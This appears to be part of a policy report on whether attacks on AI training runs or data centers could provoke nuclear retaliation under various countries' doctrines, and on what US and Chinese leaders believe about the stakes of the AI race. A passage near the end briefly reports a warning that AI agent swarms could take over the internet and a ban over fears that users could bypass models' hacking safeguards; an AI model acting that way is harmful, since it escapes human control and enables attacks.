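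The American government is more suspicious. In its 2023 report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon judged that China would probably consider a nuclear strike if a non-nuclear attack threatened its nuclear forces or their command system, or had effects close to those of a nuclear strike. The Pentagon has reasons to assume the worst about an adversary, and old textbooks don't show what Chinese leaders would do. But none of the suggested exceptions is about AI, and a strike on a data center would fall under them only if it also endangered the nuclear force or did enormous damage.

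### France, Britain, North Korea and Pakistan

France has never defined the vital interests that its nuclear weapons protect. *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints official texts in which France promises to deter any state's attack on those interests "regardless of its source or form". Only the president decides what they are. If an enemy misjudged them, France might carry out a nuclear strike as a warning, which it says it would not repeat.

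In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would build more warheads and stop publishing how many it has. Under a policy he called "forward deterrence", France may also send nuclear-capable aircraft to allied countries for limited periods, and allies may take part in its nuclear exercises. Germany, Poland, Sweden and five other countries have joined the discussions. Macron refused to give these countries a firm guarantee because he thought it would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce an adversary's uncertainty. An enemy planning to attack data centers in Germany would now be slightly less certain how France would react, but a nuclear response would seem likely only if the attack were very destructive.

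Britain would use nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence", which include defending its NATO allies, and it deliberately doesn't say when or how. It promises not to use them against states without nuclear weapons that keep their non-proliferation commitments, but reserves the right to review this promise if "emerging technologies" could have an impact comparable to chemical or biological weapons. That wording could apply to a dangerous AI system in a country without nuclear weapons. The promise never covered nuclear powers, so the wording makes no difference to the United States or China.

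North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces is much more permissive. It allows nuclear use if a deadly attack on important strategic targets has happened or seems imminent, even if the attack is non-nuclear. It requires automatic nuclear retaliation if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command.

Pakistan has no comparable official text. The best-known account of its thresholds comes from General Khalid Kidwai, who was running its nuclear planning when he spoke to two Italian physicists around the end of 2001. Kidwai said Pakistan might use nuclear weapons against India if India conquered much of its territory, destroyed much of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or destabilized it politically. India could in principle do the last two without firing a shot. These two conditions are the closest any nuclear power's reported policy comes to threatening nuclear use over economic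 and political domination, but they concern only India, and the account is about 25 years old.

### Three attacks compared

The table shows how the American, Russian and Chinese nuclear doctrines apply to attacks on each country's own AI program. "Covered" means only that the government has kept the option of a nuclear response, since none of the doctrines commits a government to one.

| Attack | United States | Russia | China |
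|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of one training run | Not covered, because the damage is too small | Not covered, unless it also disrupts nuclear forces | Ruled out by no first use |
| Missile strike on one data center | Infrastructure is covered, but one site probably isn't "significant" | Covered if the missile is ballistic, otherwise probably not | Ruled out by no first use |
| Campaign against computing and power supply | Covered if the effects are severe | Covered, probably by several clauses | Ruled out on paper, but less certain if nuclear forces are affected |

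Nuclear doctrine has almost no bearing on the sabotage of a training run. Sabotage might waste months of work and a great deal of money, but it would kill nobody. The company might not recognize the sabotage, because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. A president would need to establish that the failure was deliberate, and then who caused it, before considering retaliation.

A missile strike on one data center would be an obvious act of war, but it would set back an AI program with many other sites by only a few weeks. An American president would probably struggle to describe it as a strategic attack, but might well order a conventional strike in return. Whether Russia's doctrine covers such a strike depends more on the type of missile than on the target.

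A campaign against a country's computing and power supply fits the 2018 American wording almost exactly. Long blackouts could kill many civilians even if the attacker only wanted to shut down data centers. A physical campaign against Russia would probably involve a massed air attack, but a purely digital one might fall outside the Russian text as long as it didn't reach systems that the nuclear forces rely on.

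The declared doctrine of the United States threatens a possible nuclear response to a devastating non-nuclear attack on its computing and power supply, whereas China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. If American planners trusted that pledge, they would see much less risk of nuclear retaliation in attacking China's data centers than Chinese planners would see in attacking America's, but few of them trust it. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US Department of Defense warned that China's growing arsenal could allow it to adopt new strategies, including limited first use.

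### Shared sites and misread attacks

An attack that no doctrine covers could still cause a nuclear crisis if it damaged something besides the AI program. Strategists call it entanglement when nuclear and non-nuclear systems share equipment or locations. American early-warning satellites are an established example because they detect both nuclear and conventional missiles. An enemy might attack them to win a regional war, and the United States might think the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike.

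Data centers can be entangled with military systems. A commercial site might train AI models for a company while also running military software. Amazon's cloud, for example, runs software for the US military's Maven system. A data center and a missile base might also depend on the same power lines or communication cables. Governments don't publish where they run the software that supports nuclear command, so an attacker can't be certain that a site is purely civilian. The defender would know what the site is used for, but might not know whether the attacker knew.

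Damage to a nuclear command or warning system would change the legal category of an attack as well as its consequences. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review names these systems, Russia's infrastructure clause exists to protect them, and attacks on them are the most commonly suggested exception to China's no-first-use pledge. A missile strike on a single data center would probably not draw a nuclear response from any of the three countries, but if the data center shared a cable with one of these systems, the same strike could fall under the most sensitive part of their doctrines.

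Losing contact with a missile base would also affect what leaders expected next. Suppose Chinese leaders believe there is a 10 percent chance that missiles hitting a data center are the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. They then learn that a missile base has lost contact with its headquarters. If this loss of contact is six times as likely in an attack on the nuclear forces as in a strike meant only for the data center, the chance rises to 40 percent. Leaders who feared losing their missiles might then feel they had to launch them.

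China's early-warning system can detect a missile launch, but it can't determine before impact whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional. If China adopted a policy of firing as soon as it detected a nuclear attack, it could mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one and break its no-first-use pledge by accident. A campaign against many sites would look more like an attempt to disarm the country than a strike on one site would.

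The timing of an attack would also affect how officials interpreted it. In March 2026, unidentified drones flew for more than a week over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, the home of three squadrons of B-52 bombers. If someone had bombed an American data center then, officials would have had good reason to suspect a connection. Karl Mueller observes in his 2025 chapter for Perry World House that an open attack on a rival's military AI may suggest that the attacker is preparing for war. That suspicion would be hardest to disprove during a crisis over Taiwan, when each government would already be looking for signs that the other was about to strike.

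The Pentagon warned in its 2022 review that new cyber, space and other non-nuclear weapons would create "complex and unpredictable pathways" to escalation, partly because governments had little shared experience of them. Governments have even less experience of attacks meant to stop an AI program.

### How small an attack would have to be

Mueller thinks some attacks on AI programs are so subtle, limited or ambiguous that they would have little or no chance of provoking a nuclear response. He is also fairly sure that nobody, including the government under attack, knows in advance where the threshold for such a response lies. A president who had never considered how many data centers the country could lose before using nuclear weapons would have to decide during the attacks.

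Repeated attacks make the threshold for nuclear retaliation harder to judge. An attacker might sabotage three training runs without serious consequences and conclude that a fourth would be safe, while the defender counts the damage from all four together. The word "significant" in the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review could apply to a single attack or to a year of attacks taken together.

Large attacks are riskier for the attacker, and Mueller thinks existing nuclear and conventional forces may do much to deter them. Crippling the American AI industry by force would take much more than a few strikes with few casualties. Even a doubtful nuclear threat can deter an attack on this scale, because the attacker could lose so much.

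A government could try to reduce the uncertainty by announcing exactly which attacks would bring nuclear retaliation. Mueller points out that this can make a threat more believable but also lets the enemy learn how far it can safely go. The announcement would also bind a leader who might prefer to respond differently after an attack.

A defender could instead threaten to destroy the attacker's own data centers, but Mueller thinks a state that was losing the AI race might be happy with that exchange, because it would give up a weaker program to damage a stronger one. To deter such a state, the defender would have to threaten something it valued more. Conventional weapons could hit many such targets, so a government could make that threat without mentioning nuclear weapons.

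### Whether governments do what they declare

Russia's recent record is the best evidence that declarations can exaggerate a government's willingness to use nuclear weapons. On November 19, 2024, the day Vladimir Putin approved the new doctrine, Ukraine fired American-supplied ballistic missiles at an ammunition depot in Russia's Bryansk region. The attack met the doctrine's ballistic missile condition for using nuclear weapons, but Russia responded two days later by firing a new type of missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

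In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The drones took off from trucks inside Russia, so they did not cross the border as the clause on massed air attacks describes. But they hit part of the force Russia would use to retaliate, and Russia again responded with conventional weapons.

The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* had interpreted the revised doctrine mainly as an attempt to frighten NATO countries out of supporting Ukraine, and had not expected it to make nuclear use in that war more likely. Mueller adds that both American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out their threats over the past decade. However, Ukraine's attacks were limited and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so they don't show that Russia would be equally restrained if its electricity were shut down by the United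 States.

Declarations can also make a government look more restrained than it is. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first. After Germany reunited, East German military files showed that Warsaw Pact exercises had still assumed early nuclear use. Russia dropped the promise in 1993. Inspectors cannot verify such a pledge, and a government that has made one can still break it within minutes.

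China's no-first-use pledge has a better record, since for decades its small arsenal was suited to little except retaliation. China's nuclear buildup weakens that argument. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that China repeated its promise to keep only a minimal force while American intelligence alleged that it had put missiles in a third of its new silos. China could want the extra missiles only for retaliation, so they don't prove the pledge false, but they give its leaders options that China lacked when it made the pledge.

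A government's declared doctrine is also different from its instructions to its armed forces. The US president approves separate guidance on how the military should plan to use nuclear weapons, and most of it is secret. The 2026 strategy review will lead to a new version, and by law Congress must receive a summary 60 days before it takes effect. Chinese planners judging whether an attack on American data centers could lead to nuclear war will have to rely mostly on the public wording and whatever China's spies can find out.

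## What American leaders believe about the stakes

No public doctrine states how much an American president thinks AI matters, so outsiders have to infer it from what leaders say and do. Some of this evidence is much better than the rest.

### Words, choices and private records

Public statements are the weakest evidence of what leaders believe, because leaders can make them without giving anything up. A president who says that AI will decide the country's future may believe it, but may also want votes, investment or a larger budget. What a government is willing to give up is more revealing, and private records would be better still. Historians know from a recording of Kennedy talking to his advisers that he regretted his public warning about missiles in Cuba. Any comparable records about AI are probably secret and may stay secret for decades.

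A president's policy choices can be stronger evidence of beliefs about AI than speeches are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks a president is equally likely to regard AI as decisive or to see it mainly as a business. The first kind of president would talk about winning the AI race with a probability of 90 percent, and the second kind with a probability of 60 percent. Hearing such talk should raise the outsider's estimate that the president regards AI as decisive only from 50 to 60 percent. If the president then lets China buy powerful AI chips, which the first kind would do 10 percent of the time and the second kind 50 percent, the estimate should fall to 23 percent.

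American leaders might believe that AI is decisive, that it is one important advantage among several, or that it is an economic contest that politicians describe in security terms. The table shows roughly what each belief would lead a government to do.

| Policy | AI is decisive | AI is one important advantage | AI is an economic contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | Sell none that could help train a strong model | Sell older chips and keep back the best | Sell whatever Chinese companies will buy |
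| Public money | Spend on a wartime scale | Pay for large military programs | Leave most of it to companies |
| AI sites | Guard them like nuclear weapons plants | Guard the ones the military uses | Leave security to the owners |
| Talks with China | Seek firm limits, or refuse to share anything | Talk about accidents and misuse | Bargain over AI along with other goods |

### What officials and politicians say

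In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made one of the strongest official statements when it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). But the commission can only make recommendations, and Congress took a much smaller step in its defense law for 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

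Some officials in the Biden administration may have come closest to believing that AI would be decisive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in policy circles after ChatGPT's release: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. In this account, these ideas led officials to try to slow China down by restricting its chip supply. They can't fully explain the chip controls, because the first sweeping ones date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

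The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, also describes a race, but does not suggest that a Chinese victory would end American independence. It says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Much of the plan is about loosening regulation, building data centers and selling American AI abroad.

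Defense officials put more weight on war. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered it to become an "AI-first" fighting force and judged that moving too slowly was riskier than using AI that was imperfectly aligned with its makers' intentions. Cook and Pruet (2025), two staff members at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, had gone further, arguing that the weapons and systems the United States plans to buy cannot by themselves protect it against AI-enabled threats. Retired Air Force general David Deptula wrote in an op-ed, reported by Fortune (2026), that data is a "strategic asset" and that data centers are critical to national security. All three statements treat AI as very important in war, but an official could agree with them and still expect a country that fell behind in AI to survive.

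Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligent AI, while others want fewer rules. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) found that congressional leaders had no firm plans to regulate. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has concentrated on chips. In January his committee approved a bill that would let Congress review sales of advanced AI chips to China much as it reviews arms sales.

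The most quoted statement is Trump's. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland in September 2026, adding that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Taken literally, the remark means that AI is decisive, though a president could say the same about a trade war. Trump was answering calls for regulation, and he did not say what the winner would win.

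### Selling chips to a rival

The American government's decisions about chips are much better evidence. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved licenses for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million companies had asked to send. These figures come from records that Mast's committee released in November, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Almost 580,000 of the chips were Nvidia's, according to a Washington Post story quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026).

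The licenses included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. The Pentagon added some of them only after they had their licenses. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, training a model can take more than 100,000 chips. By number alone, the approved chips would fill nearly nine training sites of that size.

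Far fewer chips have probably reached China than the government approved. The records mark the licenses as "Approved, not shipped", according to *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in a single quarter but has since stopped shipping them (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The government's 25 percent share of those sales would be about $600 million. The approvals matter more than the deliveries for judging American beliefs, because they show what officials were willing to let China have. Officials did not know when they approved the sales that shipments would stop.

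They also seem to have been in a hurry. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the export control bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). He sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies, where someone evidently thought the sales were dangerous but was overruled (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

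A government that saw AI as a matter of survival might still have sold some chips to China. Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and take customers away from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. China also had leverage, because American industry needs its rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many weapons. But such a government would have had to be very confident that the sales would keep China dependent before strengthening a rival only months behind in AI, and it would have been unlikely to charge a commission on them.

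However, the H200 belongs to an older generation of Nvidia chips, and Trump's announcement excluded the newer and faster Blackwell chips. A government that cared only about revenue would have wanted to sell those too, since they cost more. The administration sold only chips it thought it could sell without losing the American lead. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, thinks that judgment is wrong. It argues that limited access to chips is the main thing holding Chinese developers back, and that they have stayed close only through talent, loopholes and copying from American models.

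### Money and guards

The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American economic output in its most expensive year. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion, and no federal AI program is close to that size. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but most of that was for drones and other vehicles. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is small compared with what such companies spend on computing.

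In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to build an AI platform for scientific research, called the Genesis Mission. The order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project but did not provide new money on the same scale.

Low public spending is only moderate evidence that American leaders don't think national survival depends on AI, because private companies are already paying for the race. The largest American technology companies planned to spend well over $600 billion in 2026, mainly on data centers, and a government that expected them to win might see no need to add public money. But companies build what they expect to sell, and a president who thought national survival depended on AI would probably also want to control who could use the best models, where they ran and how well the companies guarded them.

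Protecting data centers is a less expensive test of how high leaders think the stakes are, and the government has done little that is visible. The AI Action Plan calls for high-security data centers for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and for new security standards. Companies train most frontier models in ordinary commercial data centers, whose security remains largely the owners' responsibility. The Army built guarded towns for the Manhattan Project and kept their purpose secret, while AI companies announce the location and power supply of their largest sites to attract investors.

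The July 2026 decision to allow advanced chip exports to the UAE, which is within range of Iran's missiles, also fits poorly with a belief that AI chips are vital to survival. Officials might reply that the chips would serve American companies and keep an important ally away from Chinese suppliers. Those are good reasons to accept the loss of a few chips, but only for a government that could do without them.

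The government may be taking secret measures that could change this assessment, such as sharing intelligence with AI companies, watching their networks for intruders or planning to defend their data centers in a war. But guards and air defenses around the largest sites would be hard to hide.

### Trump's talks with Xi

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

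Willingness to talk about AI doesn't show which of the three beliefs leaders hold. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 because they thought nuclear weapons could destroy them both, but governments also hold talks about routine trade in goods such as soybeans. The content of the talks is more informative. Neither the United States nor China accepted limits on training, chips or military use. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments".

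The visit covered much more than AI. China promised to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal, the two countries agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and an American zoo is to receive two pandas, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The governments also extended their trade truce by two months and left disputes over technology restrictions for the next round of negotiations.

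A president who thought China might soon use AI to dominate the United States would probably have sought more than an incident channel. He could have demanded inspections, warned China about what the United States would not accept, or offered mutual restraint. Trump may have raised such things privately, but nothing the two governments announced suggests that he did. An incident channel helps governments that expect accidents avoid misunderstanding them, and it does not require either side to give up any of its AI program.

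### The report about striking data centers

The most widely reported American discussion of using force over AI comes from outside the government. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes for CNAS, divides the approach of AGI into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing it, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. The report recommends an exercise on American intervention against a Chinese AGI program, though its executive summary doesn't mention bombing. It also recommends talks with China that would cover the possible arrival of AGI.

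Press coverage focused on the military options. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a lagging state could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The article also quotes him on the possibility of bombing data centers with conventional weapons. The French site Developpez.com reports that the report calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

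At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, answered that striking data centers over how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness".

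None of this is American policy. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so its reports give only their authors' views. Stokes worked on national security for Joe Biden as an adviser on his vice-presidential staff during the Obama administration, according to USCC's *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024). He doesn't always advocate confrontation. In May, Stokes and Remler (2026) urged Trump to talk to China about military AI, arguing that successful talks would lower the risk of a superpower conflict.

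An article in The Dispatch (2025) described other proposals in Washington as ranging from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to military preemption. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, is closer to the administration. Its report *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) accuses China of stealing American models and sabotaging American AI development, and calls for the government to "go on offense". But the measures it outlines are for Congress, which does not order air strikes.

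If the government ran the exercise Stokes recommends, that would be weak evidence that it expected to attack, because military staffs plan for many wars their governments hope never to fight. The exercise could also persuade officials that their options were worse than they had assumed, particularly if someone played the Chinese side well. An official warning to China, or an order to the armed forces to keep a strike ready, would be stronger evidence. No such warning or order is publicly known.

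### Whether to slow down

The Americans who expect the most from AI are often the ones building it, and in 2026 many of them asked for a slower pace. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter in July asking the government to build the means to pace development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He promised to let outside evaluators into his company, asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety, and called for negotiations with China. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported a slowdown.

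In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the American lead is four to nine months, a single wait would use up between a fifth and three-quarters of it, unless China waited too. People who want to slow down may also want tight chip controls, partly because a longer lead would make a pause less risky.

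Trump rejected the idea and called the companies' warnings "a hoax". He said that robots would not take over the world and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart" president. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect an established company from newer rivals. Sacks wrote that a company with frightening unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. He also suspected that the companies feared being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

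Trump's reasons for refusing to slow down suggest that he does not think the race is decisive. He dismisses as a hoax the AI that Amodei fears, which would have to be extraordinarily capable. An AI that let China disarm or dominate the United States would also have to be extraordinarily capable, so Trump has less reason to expect one. Someone could believe that AI will be both immensely powerful and perfectly obedient, and Hegseth's preference for speed over alignment comes somewhat closer to that view. Trump has not made that argument in detail, and he talks more about growth, investment and staying ahead.

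The administration has nevertheless slowed an American company when it saw a specific danger. In June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for about two weeks because it feared that users could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. According to Garekar, it had to use export control law because no law dealt specifically with AI safety. The ban suggests that the administration does not regard AI as just another industry, although if it believed every week of the race counted, it might have looked for a remedy that kept the models in use.

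### An advantage to keep, at a price

The record best fits the belief that AI is one important advantage among several. The government approved H200 sales, which is hard to explain if leaders think AI is decisive, but it excluded Blackwell chips, which it would have little reason to do if they saw AI only as a business. Trump may see AI more as a business than the rest of his government does, since his deal exchanged chips for revenue and agencies in it objected to some of the sales. His view matters most because a president can order a strike that his advisers oppose or refuse one that they all recommend.

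On this reading, Trump currently has little reason to risk nuclear war to stop China's AI program, because he probably sees only a small chance that falling behind would be decisive. There is much less evidence of how he would respond to an attack on data centers on American soil.

American leaders also made all these choices while they believed they were ahead. That belief makes it easier to sell a rival last year's chips or dismiss talk of superintelligence. Stokes wants officials to rehearse a situation in which China makes a surprise breakthrough and is about to reach AGI first. A president in that situation might start to take "whoever wins AI, wins" literally.

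## What Chinese leaders and strategists believe about the stakes

China's leaders already tolerate being behind the United States in AI. If the American lead became permanent and decisive, they would have to accept it or take large risks to end it. Outsiders know less about what Chinese leaders believe than about what American leaders believe, because Beijing publishes no records of disputed decisions and party officials approve important texts before publication.

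The evidence comes from people with very unequal power. Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party, the state and the commission that commands the armed forces, so he would make any decision about war. Military officers would advise him. Scholars and company founders often write more candidly than Xi or the officers, but have no part in such decisions.

### What Xi says AI is for

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's roughly two dozen top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi called AI a "strategic technology" that was leading a new scientific and industrial revolution. He said China had to face the gaps in its abilities, master advanced chips and basic software, and "win superiority" in the field. (The Chinese word for superiority can also mean advantage.)

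Most of Xi's speech was about industry, though some of its phrases would suit a leader who saw AI as a race. He wanted AI to be "strongly oriented toward applications" and talked about upgrading factories, sharing data and training talent. He also said AI brought unprecedented risks, but he did not mention AGI or say what would happen to a country that came second.

Xi's speeches in 2026 are similar. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, he compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He said it must always stay under human control and should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). In a November speech to Asia-Pacific leaders, he called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026).

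Xi gave these 2026 speeches to foreigners whose business and goodwill China wants, so he would probably have sounded reassuring whatever he believed. The day before his November remarks, for example, he offered executives a huge testing ground for robots and self-driving cars (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). His statements to party officials are better evidence, although Xinhua publishes only summaries of them.

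At a meeting on the economy on July 30, 2026, the Politburo called for more work on "AI Plus", the policy of spreading AI through the whole economy (Jiemian News' *中共中央政治局：深入实施“人工智能+”行动，发展智能经济新形态* (2026)). At a Politburo study session on the armed forces the same day, Xi asked for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and the gradual creation of an "intelligent military system" (Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026)). He evidently wants AI for the military as well as the economy, but neither goal requires AGI.

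### Half a sentence on AGI

The Chinese cabinet's AI Plus policy, issued in August 2025, sets targets of 70 percent adoption of AI devices and applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China could meet both targets with models that are months behind the best. Officials also judge progress by the size of the industry. A planning official told reporters that AI-related industries were worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in 2025 and would probably grow by over 30 percent in 2026 (Peng 2026, *科技盛会发出“动员令” 中国奋力迈向科技强国建设新征程*).

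China's legislature adopted the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)* reports more than 50 mentions of AI in the draft. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) notes that the plan lists AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy. But an online post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. The planners want China to "explore development paths" for it.

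China's 15th Five-Year Plan may not refer to AGI. Its term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, which would describe an ordinary chatbot. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, while others trace the same words to a 2017 plan and translate them differently. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* adds that "exploring pathways" does not commit the government to a date or to one technical approach. The planners also want models for particular industries and give a lot of space to robots.

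In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of events in China to judge whether and how far the country is pursuing AGI. He concludes that the truth is probably a messy and changing mix of all four. According to CNAS's summary, AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes AI as a whole as a higher priority, writing in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees it as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

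Judging by these documents, Chinese leaders had probably not concluded by early 2026 that AGI would decide the contest with the United States. The documents are much weaker evidence of what those leaders will think in 2028, because officials wrote the plan before most of the AI breakthroughs of 2026.

### Security with the Party at its center

Xi introduced "comprehensive national security" in April 2014. The concept covers threats from abroad, which is mainly what most governments mean by "national security", but also the economy, culture, technology, food and much else. Officials first listed 11 kinds of security and now list about 20, including the security of AI. They treat political security as the foundation of all the others and define its core as the safety of the regime and the political system, which in practice means the Communist Party's hold on power.

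The same ranking appears in Chinese diplomacy. "Core interest" is the nearest Chinese equivalent of a vital interest. In 2009 Dai Bingguo, then China's senior foreign policy official, told American officials that China's first core interest was to preserve its basic system and state security, and that sovereignty and territory came second.

Chinese leaders also describe technological dependence as a danger. In 2016 Xi told internet officials and executives that relying on others for core technology was China's greatest hidden danger. The United States soon gave him evidence, first by cutting off particular Chinese companies and then, from 2022, by limiting the whole country's access to advanced AI chips. In July 2026 he urged scientists to speed up "high-level self-reliance" and make China a leading scientific power by 2035 (Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech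 innovation* (2026)). The next day Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told them to use AI to accelerate discovery, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026).

An analyst can combine these ideas into an argument that losing the AI race would threaten the regime. The table separates what Chinese officials have said from what the analyst adds.

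| Step in the argument | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The Party's hold on power is the foundation of national security | Official doctrine |
| Dependence on foreign core technology endangers national security | Xi and other officials |
| AI is a strategic technology | Xi, April 2025 |
| A rival's lasting lead in AI would endanger the Party's rule | The analyst's inference |
| Chinese leaders would risk nuclear war to prevent that | The analyst's inference |

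The fourth step is plausible. An American AI lead might slow China's growth, cause it to lose a war over Taiwan, or give foreigners better tools for turning Chinese citizens against the Party. Xi's view of the Soviet collapse suggests he would worry most about the last. In a leaked speech from December 2012, he blamed the collapse on officials who had stopped believing in communism and an army that no longer obeyed the Soviet party. He put much less weight on Soviet technology.

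The Party can resist foreign persuasion without using force. It blocks foreign chatbots, and its 2023 rules on generative AI require Chinese chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Those rules also show that the Party worries Chinese AI might weaken its control, which gives it a reason not to build the most powerful system as fast as it can.

The fifth step is much weaker. Suppose a Chinese leader rates the harm of nuclear war at 100, losing power at 90, and the other drawbacks of striking the American program at 2. The leader thinks a strike would have a 40 percent chance of working. With a 3 percent chance that falling behind would be decisive, the expected benefit of striking is 0.4 × 0.03 × 90, or about 1, which is less than the other drawbacks, so the leader would not strike. At 30 percent, the benefit would be almost 11, and the leader would accept a nuclear risk of up to about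 9 percent. The earlier example of race talk, with the same odds but a loss of 60, gave about 5 percent.

Fear for the regime would therefore make it more dangerous if Chinese leaders changed their minds about AGI, but that fear alone doesn't give them a motive for war. It could also make them more cautious, since a nuclear war would probably end the Party's rule and a lost conventional war might too. No Chinese leader is known to have described a rival's AI as a reason to fight.

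### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military thinkers describe modernization as three overlapping stages. Mechanization adds machines, informatization adds networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI and other new technologies (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026, *China's Military AI Wish List*). In intelligentized warfare, AI helps commanders understand what is happening, choose targets and direct unmanned weapons faster than the enemy can respond.

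China's 2019 defense white paper cautiously brought intelligent warfare into official policy, describing it as "on the horizon" and admitting that the armed forces had not yet finished mechanizing. It also warned of "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap between generations of weapons, so Chinese officials were writing about the danger of a military breakthrough elsewhere well before ChatGPT. Xi told the Party congress in 2022 to develop unmanned and intelligent combat forces faster. The new five-year plan makes the move toward intelligent warfare a military priority, according to the defense publisher Janes.

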